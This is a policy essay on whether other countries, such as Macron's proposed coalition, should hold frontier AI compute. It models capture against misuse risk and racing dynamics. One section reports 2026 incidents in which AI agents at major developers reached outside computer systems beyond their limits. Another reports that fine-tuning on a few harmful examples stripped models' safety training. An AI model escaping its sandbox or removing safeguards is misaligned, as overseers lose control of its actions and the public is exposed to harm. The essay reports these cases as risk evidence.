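President Macron wants a third source of frontier AI. In his speech to the UN on 22 September 2026, he proposed that a "coalition of independents" pool computing power and investment to develop a shared open-source frontier model, according to Boursorama's *Macron appelle à redonner toute sa place à l'ONU* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Macron urges world to ‘stand firm’ against ‘abuse of power by empires’* (2026) quotes him saying he did not want anyone to become "the vassal of one of the great powers". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had made a similar case at Davos in January, saying Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies).

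The membership is unsettled. In Seoul in April, Macron named South Korea, Japan, Brazil, India, Australia and Canada as possible partners, according to Torre News' *Macron urges nations not to be ‘vassals’ of US or China*. All six are democracies, and their distance from one another should leave them less exposed to each other's politics than neighbours would be. Macron has also invited the Gulf states, which would bring capital and energy but are monarchies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues suspect of wanting AI for surveillance.

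*Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2026) argues that only the United States and China can aspire to control every stage of AI production, and that other countries shouldn't try. It recommends a shared international system built on models that anyone may use, study, modify and pass on. If the weights are public, no government can withdraw them. But a captured leading state could also use them, as could anyone else with enough chips.

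Pooling scattered chips also does not create a frontier training site. The coalition would probably have to put most of the machines in one or two places, and a host country could interrupt training if its politics changed. Members would keep the models already released, but they might have no way to produce the next one.

So far the plans are small and mostly European. In July the EU launched an initiative for at least seven "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and the hope of €20 billion more from private investors, according to Elbalad News' *ماكرون يدعو أوروبا لتوفير الحوسبة والتمويل* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure this year at about $670 billion. They describe each gigafactory as having around 100,000 chips. If each chip has the computing power of two and a half H100s, seven sites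 would have about 1.75 million H100e, only slightly more than Colossus 2 has now.

On 2 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister brought European technology companies together in Paris. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said there that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technology over the past year, as HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* reports. Mistral and the Dutch lithography company ASML agreed to expand Europe's computing capacity, but UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026) adds that Macron had no timelines or budgets yet. A joint French and Dutch declaration mentions a planned 240-megawatt data centre in northern France, which the Amsterdam company Nebius is building for €8 billion, according to IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware*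 (2026). A European operator on European soil would meet two of the conditions for resisting an American order.

Dependence on foreign chips would still be a problem. Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron* reports that Mistral chose Nvidia processors for its cloud platform. Macron said at the time that Europe wanted to cooperate with American and Chinese suppliers by choice rather than depend on them.

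The coalition would also be vulnerable to French politics. Macron leaves office in May 2027, before the coalition could have trained much, and his successor may not want to pay for a model that other countries can use for free. The other members could carry on without France if they had their own sites and engineers, but they would have to start again if the main training site were in France.

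## Proliferation: when one failure among many is enough

The independence that lets a coalition defy a captured American government also lets it ignore a well-run one. If Macron's partners build their own data centres, train their own model and keep its weights, they increase the number of holders, which critics call proliferation. How much the increase matters depends on how many holders have to fail before a particular harm occurs.

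### Every holder or any holder

Suppose there are five holders and each fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. With a single holder, both chances are 0.1. Going from one holder to five therefore makes total failure ten thousand times less likely, but makes at least one failure about four times as likely.

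A global dictatorship requires every holder of frontier compute to fail, or at least every holder strong enough to resist. An engineered pandemic requires only one holder to fail, and so does theft of model weights, because a thief needs only one copy.

Failures can also have a common cause, such as a flaw in software that all the holders use. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance of a shock that makes all five holders fail together. To keep each holder's total risk at 0.1, its chance of failing if the shock doesn't happen must be about 0.053.

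| | Every holder fails | At least one holder fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five independent holders | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| Five holders with a common shock | 0.05 | 0.275 |

The shock makes total failure five thousand times more likely but cuts the chance of at least one failure by a third. Correlation therefore weakens the protection against capture but makes proliferation less dangerous. The worst case for proponents of spreading compute is a group of allies whose politics deteriorate together while their developers make unrelated mistakes.

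The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction in 1983 between two kinds of public good. The supply of a best-shot good depends on the largest single contribution, and the supply of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest. Hal Varian illustrates this with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. A city's defence is a best-shot good if it has several walls and only the highest matters, but a weakest-link good if it has one wall and attackers climb over the lowest point. The survival of at least one free society with advanced AI is roughly a best-shot good, while keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists is a weakest-link good.

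Varian shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people with different costs join, because a newcomer may be the least willing to make an effort. In his model, adding people makes no difference if everyone has the same costs and benefits. But the risk of an independent accident grows with each added holder, even when all holders are equally careful.

His model also suggests that holders will respond to each other's carelessness. If one developer protects its weights badly, a rival with a similar model gains little by protecting its own much better. With best-shot goods, by contrast, the agent with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. Several allies with their own AI might therefore leave the strongest among them to resist a captured United States.

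### How bad misuse has to be

To compare the two dangers, let c be each holder's chance of political capture, m its chance of catastrophic misuse (including accidents), and n the number of holders. Suppose that misuse is k times as bad as capture. Suppose also that capture does harm only if it happens to every holder, that one case of misuse is enough for catastrophe, and that all these events are independent. The expected harm is then

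one holder: c + mk

n holders: cⁿ + [1 − (1 − m)ⁿ]k

Spreading compute is better if the second total is lower, which means that

k < (c − cⁿ) / [1 − (1 − m)ⁿ − m]

With three holders, a capture risk of 0.1 and a misuse risk of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.099/0.0197, or about 5. Spreading is better unless misuse is more than about five times as bad as capture. If the misuse risk is 0.05, the break-even ratio falls to about 1.1.

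These ratios are easier to judge by asking how much value would remain in a world under permanent capture. Misuse that destroys everything is five times as bad as capture only if a captured world would keep 80 per cent of the value of a free one. Few people would rate a permanent dictatorship that highly, so at a misuse risk of 0.01 most would favour spreading compute. At 0.05, anyone who thinks a captured world would keep more than about 6 per cent of the value should prefer a single holder. But someone who cares mostly about the distant future may consider permanent capture worse than a disaster from which civilisation recovers.

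The assumption that only joint capture counts is generous to proponents. The table shows the break-even ratio for three holders under other assumptions.

| How capture does harm | Misuse risk 0.01 | Misuse risk 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Only if all three fall, independent risks | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Only if all three fall, common shock of 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Partial capture counts, square-root value function | 2.2 | 0.5 |
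| In proportion to the share of compute captured | 0 | 0 |
| Fully, as soon as any one falls | never worth spreading | never worth spreading |

If harm is proportional to the share of compute captured, spreading compute leaves the expected harm from capture unchanged, as with the linear value function, so any extra misuse risk makes spreading worse overall. If one captured state could overrun the others, a single failure is enough for capture to harm them all, and having more holders makes such a failure more likely.

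The second holder reduces the chance of total capture from 0.1 to 0.01, and the third reduces it to 0.001. Each adds about 0.01 to the chance of misuse. On the most generous assumptions, the second holder is worth having if misuse is less than about nine times as bad as capture, but the third is worth having only if misuse is at least slightly less bad than capture. Someone who accepts the case for a second holder could easily reject a fifth.

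The result also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the misuse risk is 1 per cent a year for ten years and the capture risk for the whole decade is still 0.1, the total misuse risk is about 0.10 with one holder and 0.26 with three, and the break-even ratio drops to 0.6. Since nobody knows the annual risk, or how soon better defences might reduce it, these figures are useful only for finding out which assumptions someone would have to hold.

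### Drawing from the urn

Many arguments against having more holders use an image from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

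The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
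- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. One of his examples is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In another, five semi-skilled people can make a pathogen in a year, and a single release would kill billions. He thinks civilisation would probably survive for only a few years in the second. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

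Some opponents of having several AGI projects have adapted the urn. In their version, each ball is an AI system, some systems are safe while others pursue harmful goals of their own, and more projects mean more draws. They add that attack is easier than defence, so building a safe system three months before someone else builds a dangerous one may not help much. They prefer a single, tightly controlled process that draws rarely, inspects each system carefully and uses the safe ones to improve the odds before drawing again.

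But the number of draws depends on how many systems people train, and a single developer that trains a new model every few months also draws often. A single developer's advantage is that it can stop without anyone else's agreement. The draws are also not independent. If all developers use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, a sole developer would run into it too, so adding others would increase the risk by less than the calculation for independent holders implies.

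Defenders of multiple projects also point out that one success may help everybody. A developer might find a reliable way to make AI safe and share it, or show by experiment that standard training produces dangerous systems. Critics answer that the method would be a valuable trade secret, and that experimental evidence would help only if some authority could make the other developers act on it. Both sides may be right, since one developer is enough to discover a safety method (a best-shot good), but safety then depends on every developer using it (a weakest-link good).

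Bostrom's analysis supports the critics less when there are few holders. He notes that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would do so, a handful of actors with that ability is not very alarming. Five states with frontier compute are unlikely to include one whose leaders want to end civilisation. The danger from a small group comes mainly from accidents and from incentives that would tempt an ordinary leader, such as fear that a rival will attack first.

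He illustrates the second danger with Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute. Competent people working for an established nuclear power made this mistake, so limiting a technology to experienced holders does not eliminate this kind of risk.

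Bostrom thinks a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance, and in some scenarios real-time surveillance of everyone. A faction that captured such a system would have nearly everything it needed for permanent rule. He says his argument does not settle whether such a system is desirable, because other considerations also matter.

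### Good intentions and the most optimistic holder

Holders can also cause a disaster while trying to help. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning agents, any one of whom can take an action that affects everyone. For AI, the action might be publishing the weights of a powerful model.

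Each agent estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that the action is in fact harmful and that each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N agents acts is then

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 0.16. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five. This can happen even if no agent is selfish and their estimates are accurate on average, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent, who is likely to be the most mistaken.

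One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine that opposed nuclear secrecy, then pieced the mechanism together and published it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone. In one version of their model, an action's value is as likely to be positive as negative, and the typical error in estimating it is as large as the typical value. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold rises to 1. A developer considering releasing a model should therefore ask why others with similar models have not released theirs.

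The relevant number of agents is the number who can decide to publish, which may differ from the number of host countries. An American company that opens a data centre in Abu Dhabi adds another site for thieves to attack but no new decision-maker. A French developer with its own operator and weights is a new decision-maker. The independence that makes a foreign holder useful against a captured United States also lets it release a dangerous model without anyone's permission.

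Refusing to go along with the majority can be valuable too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the recommendation and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support it. Their model also has an opposite case, in which an action needs everyone's consent and the most pessimistic agent can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. Fewer independent decision-makers would mean fewer reckless releases, but also fewer people able to publish something that a captured government wanted to hide.

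### Waltz, Sagan and the bomb

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world more dangerous. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Kenneth Waltz (1981) rejected the common view that more nuclear states must mean a greater chance of nuclear war. He thought people who held it imagined dangers without estimating how likely they were. In his view, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that leaders have little reason to risk it. He concluded that gradual spread was "more to be welcomed than feared".

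Scott Sagan, in a later book also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that states do not always act in their own interests, because large organisations carry out their decisions. These organisations follow routines, look for information in familiar places and pursue narrow goals. For nuclear deterrence to be stable,

1. no state may attack a rival to stop it from getting the bomb;
2. each side's weapons must be able to survive a first strike;
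3. nobody may set off a weapon by accident or without authority.

Sagan expects military organisations to put all three at risk unless civilians control them firmly. Officers are trained to think about defeating an enemy and may leave the political aftermath to others, so a preventive attack looks more attractive to them. He treats the United States as a hard test for his theory because its military is professional and under strong civilian control. If such problems occur even there, they are likely to be worse in states with weaker institutions.

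*Arms Control Wonk's "Kenneth Waltz" (2009)* calls the debate an unfair fight, since Sagan needs to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is again the difference between any failure and total failure. It also makes the historical record hard to interpret. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since. The chance of getting through that period without one being used would have been only about 10 per cent if the annual risk were 3 per cent, and about 46 per cent if it were 1 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a high annual risk, but it cannot rule out one that would be unacceptable over a century or two.

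Waltz's work only partly supports the case for spreading compute. He also attributed the long peace to bipolarity, because two great powers could judge each other's strength more easily than three or more could. He was relaxed about new nuclear states partly because they would remain much weaker than the superpowers. Three blocs with equal shares of frontier compute would be closer to the arrangement he considered dangerous. Stephen Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, likewise warns that several regional nuclear rivalries may be harder to manage than the Cold War was.

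Compute also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly support Sagan's argument. A state that gives away a warhead has one fewer, and making another requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, and the thief then needs only enough chips to run the model.

Misuse is also harder to detect than a nuclear test, since satellite images of a data centre can't show whether people are using it to design medicines or plan a cyberattack.

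Deterrence requires the victim to know whom to punish. A ballistic missile has a visible launch site, but an engineered pathogen or an attack through hijacked computers may not reveal who sent it. The threat of retaliation also cannot deter an accident, and terrorists with stolen model weights may have no territory to retaliate against. Waltz's argument still applies to open aggression by a state, so it supports giving other countries the means to resist a captured government, but it is a weak answer to concerns about misuse.

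Sagan suggests that the United States share technology that makes other countries' nuclear weapons safer without making them more ready for use, such as better security for storage sites. The leading AI state could similarly teach new holders how to protect their model weights. Sagan warns that such help could backfire if it persuaded new nuclear states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. Security advice might likewise make a country feel safe training more dangerous models than it would have attempted alone.

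### Agents that left their limits

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that established holders fail too, not only newcomers. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, reached external computer systems in incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, some of the world's richest and most experienced AI developers. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so we cannot use them to estimate m, but they make it hard to treat the risk at any one developer as negligible.

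All four companies are American, so concentrating compute in one country has not produced a single, careful holder. If the five leading American developers each have an independent misuse risk of 0.01, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.049. Two more developers abroad would raise it to 0.068. If the two foreign developers instead replaced two of the American ones, the chance would stay at 0.049, because misuse risk in this model depends on the number of developers, not their nationality.

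Failures at different developers can also have a common source. If several hire the same contractor to set up their tests, one mistake by the contractor may let agents from more than one company reach the internet. A new developer abroad would probably use many of the same contractors, chips and software. It would then be less likely to fail alone, but more likely to be dealing with the same emergency as other developers when they needed its help.

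### Spread without new data centres

Defenders of diversification answer that dangerous capabilities can spread even if frontier compute does not. Many open models run on hardware too small to count as frontier compute. Gomes reports that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

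Safeguards on these models are easy to remove. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, to undo the safety training of Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI had never published. Ten harmful examples were enough, and the attack cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service. Keeping weights secret is therefore not enough to protect the safeguards if customers can fine-tune the model. Both models are far less capable than today's, so the experiment is better evidence that safeguards are weak than that someone could now cause a catastrophe by removing them.

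Gomes also argues that restrictions may move activity out of sight. If people can't get access through providers that keep records, some will turn to smugglers, foreign cloud companies or models on their own machines. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips with false shipping papers. The case shows that export controls can be evaded, but not how much more would have been shipped without them.

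Theft can spread the best closed models too. Suppose thieves have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a single project. With three projects, each might attract less effort, and the chance of theft from each might fall to about 33 per cent. The chance of at least one successful theft would then rise to about 70 per cent. Keeping that overall chance at 50 per cent would require the chance for each project to fall to about 21 per cent. A single project could also afford better security, although it would be a more valuable target.

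This reply helps proponents more when the existing danger is larger. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will cause a catastrophe with open or stolen weights, regardless of how many holders there are. Going from one holder to three would raise the total risk from 0.208 to 0.224, and the break-even ratio would only rise from 5 to about 6.3. If the existing risk were 80 per cent, the ratio would be about 25. The reply is therefore strong only for someone who already thinks a catastrophe is very likely.

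A new holder can also release open models, as Macron's coalition intends to do with its shared model. If that model is near the frontier, one additional holder could give dangerous capabilities to thousands of people. That would be much closer to Bostrom's five-person team with a pathogen than to a world with a few more careful states. Spreading data centres and publishing weights are separate choices, and someone could support the first while opposing the second for the most dangerous models.

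### What defenders gain

The calculations so far treat other holders as bystanders, but they can use their compute to find software flaws, detect outbreaks and design vaccines. Suppose that each of three holders has a misuse risk of 0.01 and that each of the other two has an independent chance d of stopping the harm. The total risk is then roughly

3 × 0.01 × (1 − d)²

This risk drops below 0.01, the risk with a single holder, if d is more than about 0.42. The comparison assumes that nobody could stop a sole holder's mistake. That is too pessimistic, since a sole holder could also use its AI to limit the damage.

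Whether 0.42 is realistic depends on the threat. Designing a vaccine is a best-shot good, because one laboratory's success can protect everyone once factories have made enough doses. Containing an outbreak before the vaccine is ready is closer to a weakest-link good, because a single country that fails can infect the others. In computer security, one defender can find a flaw and tell everyone, but each organisation then has to install the fix. Defenders with plenty of compute may therefore find solutions quickly and still be too late if many people have to act on them.

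Defenders could rent this help from American companies, which would avoid creating more holders. But a government that relies on a foreign model can lose it with little notice, as 15 allied governments did with Mythos in June 2026. Much defensive work means running a finished model rather than training one. So a country could get a good part of the benefit with inference chips and a model it had the right to run locally, though it would have to protect the weights.

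Some defences do not depend on who holds the chips. Bostrom suggests requiring background checks for people who work in certain biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. An AI model might still explain how to make a pathogen, but its user would have more trouble obtaining the material. If such measures cut each holder's misuse risk from 0.05 to 0.01, the break-even ratio for three holders would rise from about 1.1 to 5.

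## Racing: whether more holders means less safety

The misuse calculations so far have used the same risk for each holder, however many there are. According to the racing objection, rivals make one another careless, so spreading compute raises the risk at each holder as well as the number of holders. Even a modest effect could make spreading compute the worse choice. Suppose each holder, whether alone or one of three, has a capture risk of 0.1, and that with three holders, capture does harm only if all three are captured. Suppose also that a sole holder has a misuse risk of 0.01. If misuse is twice as bad as capture, spreading compute across three holders stops being worthwhile once racing pushes each holder's misuse risk above about 0.02. If the two are equally bad, the limit is just under 0.04.

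### How the race works

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish.

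A team's utility is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally able, and they take no precautions.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

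se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

The reasoning changes if everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to protect its lead over the runner-up, Δ. It chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

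Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could win only by lowering its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a utility of less than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its utility is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). The table gives the chance of disaster in all three cases when µ is 2.

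| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this table, neither more teams nor more information ever makes the race safer. Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams. With full information, three teams at an enmity of 0.5 are safer than two at an enmity of 1.

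Extra teams reduce the danger, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

### Contenders and leads

When all capabilities are known, the number of teams affects safety only by changing the lead, which is the gap between the best two teams. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it tends to shrink as teams join. But adding a team far behind the best two doesn't change the lead, so it doesn't change the risk. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8 and 60 per cent with a lead of 0.4, whether there are two teams or twenty.

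Counting AI projects is a poor way to measure a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most of them cannot be serious contenders today because frontier compute is so concentrated.

Spreading compute adds a contender only if a new party controls the chips, so another American-run site in Abu Dhabi would not add one. If Macron's coalition trains its own frontier model, it becomes a new contender, but the leaders have little reason to hurry until it gets close to them.

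However, compute abroad can narrow the lead without adding a new holder, because an existing follower may rent it. In November 2026 the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Under the race model, such remote access is more worrying than a new European developer a few years behind.

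Who is catching up also matters. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their reasoning extends to teams with different levels of enmity. The leader has to be careless enough that no follower wants to undercut its safety, so its safety level depends on how far behind and how hostile each follower is. Suppose a rival with an enmity of 1 is 0.6 behind, which limits the leader's safety to 0.6. An ally with an enmity of 0.5 is closer, at 0.4 behind, but would by itself allow a safety level of 0.8. Adding the ally therefore makes no difference to the leader's safety, and would lower it only if the ally came within 0.3 of the leader.

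This is a point in favour of allied hosts, though their politics may fail along with those of the United States. The point assumes that allies would not much mind an American success, but some may mind it more since the suspension of Fable 5 in June.

### What newer models change

Some recent work supports the old result about numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

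But in both of these models each team makes only one decision, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that develop their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm and ends when development ends. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a long enough delay, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

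Openness therefore limits the race here, while in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it made things worse. The two results concern different information, since a developer has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Satellite images of a data centre, however, can't show that training has stopped.

When firms are only moderately confident that their rivals are rational, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

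Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on the race also holds for more than two firms, which makes it possible to ask how much each extra contender adds. In one of their examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows as technology improves. With n firms, the latest point at which they stop is the technology level t where

β + γ(1 − 1/n) = λ₀e^(κt)

The left side is the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress. It consists of growth in the prize, β, and the gain from taking market share from rivals, which depends on γ. The right side is the risk of disaster at level t. The table uses values from one of the paper's figures (β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4).

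| Developers | Latest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 89% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these parameters for AI, but the pattern is more useful. The second developer adds most of the risk, and a sixth would raise the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. A world with a single careful developer would therefore take on much more risk by adding another. With five American developers already competing, one more abroad should add little racing, as long as it doesn't also intensify the hostility.

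*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of it. The firms race if the risk is low, but keep pace with safety research without outside enforcement if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so the result depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

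If the annual risk, λ, is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, both firms are better off pacing than racing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both develop at full speed. Suppose g is one half and α − β is 40 per cent a year. The threshold is then 0.2, or about an 18 per cent chance of disaster every year. Firms that care only about their own profits would accept this very high risk before they even agreed that slowing down was in their interest.

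Governments might agree to pace AI development sooner than firms would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms consider only the profits that a disaster would destroy. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if firms also considered some of the harm to everyone else, and they think their results might apply to the United States and China. A government that answers to its citizens has more reason than a company to consider their lives, although an unaccountable ruler may consider only his own power.

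Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model too. If a firm can develop a system internally for months before its rival finds out, it can gain a larger lead by cheating. More holders under different governments would probably mean more places to hide such work.

### Does a lead buy time or provoke rivals?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a clear democratic lead would leave room for genuine oversight, and that achieving this lead requires "a shift in relative progress", not a faster build-out everywhere. Hadshar and Davidson, in their note for Forethought, think a larger American lead would give the United States less incentive to race. They conclude that faster American development now could mean less racing later. The United States would have more time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they expect safety work to be especially valuable.

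In the earlier growth model, a leader that reached a given level in three years could pause for up to twelve years before a follower with one-fifth of its compute caught up. If the follower had three-quarters of the leader's compute, the pause could last only one year. Copying and theft would shorten both periods. A rival strong enough to check a captured United States therefore also takes away most of the time that a healthy United States would have to be careful.

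A lead has no safety value unless the leader uses it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson warn that slowing down may be politically difficult if the country built its lead to beat China. A government that has spent years telling voters it must win will have trouble explaining why it is slowing down when it is close to winning.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. If both are true, they argue, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. China would have strong reasons to act before an American project finished, and would gain less by waiting as the American lead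 grew.

Some describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a state's payoff is 1 if both hold back, 0.8 if it races alone, 0.3 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Holding back is the better choice if the state is more than 60 per cent sure that the other will do the same. If racing alone were worth more than 1, the state would do better by racing even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

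The dilemma states face depends on how dangerous they think winning would be for the winner. A government that expects to control superintelligence perfectly may see being the only one to race as the best outcome. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also suggest in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. However, it matters less whether researchers agree about the game than whether the two governments do.

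Followers may also become more careless as they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which falling behind led human participants to develop AI less safely. A laboratory game is weak evidence about states, but it exposes a gap in the argument for a long lead. The lead gives the leader time to take precautions, but the follower may gamble to catch up and cause a disaster that could harm everyone.

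Hadshar and Davidson find it unclear whether centralising American AI development would increase or reduce racing with China. Combining several companies' chips would speed up the American project. But China might centralise too, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. Their best guess is that the race would intensify, though they recognise that China may lack the compute to respond.

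It is uncertain how China would react to a decision to spread compute. Beijing might see chips sent to Europe as reassurance that no single American project will dominate, or as a sign of a larger hostile coalition. The effect on racing would depend on whether the new holders coordinated their plans with Washington, and on what China believed those plans were.

### Racing inside one country

The leading developers are all in the United States, and they still race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Their answers fit a trust dilemma much better than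 a prisoner's dilemma.

In February, Anthropic changed its commitment to pause so that it depends on the company's lead. The race model predicts this, since a developer with a small lead in the model takes fewer precautions. But Anthropic and OpenAI both later paused some of their work, so companies with close rivals can still pause. A company that pauses temporarily may lose only part of its position, whereas the model treats the race as a single contest in which the winner takes everything.

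In September, Amodei went further and called for the industry to pace the frontier by slowing the growth of capabilities until safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Some other technology leaders dissented, and critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

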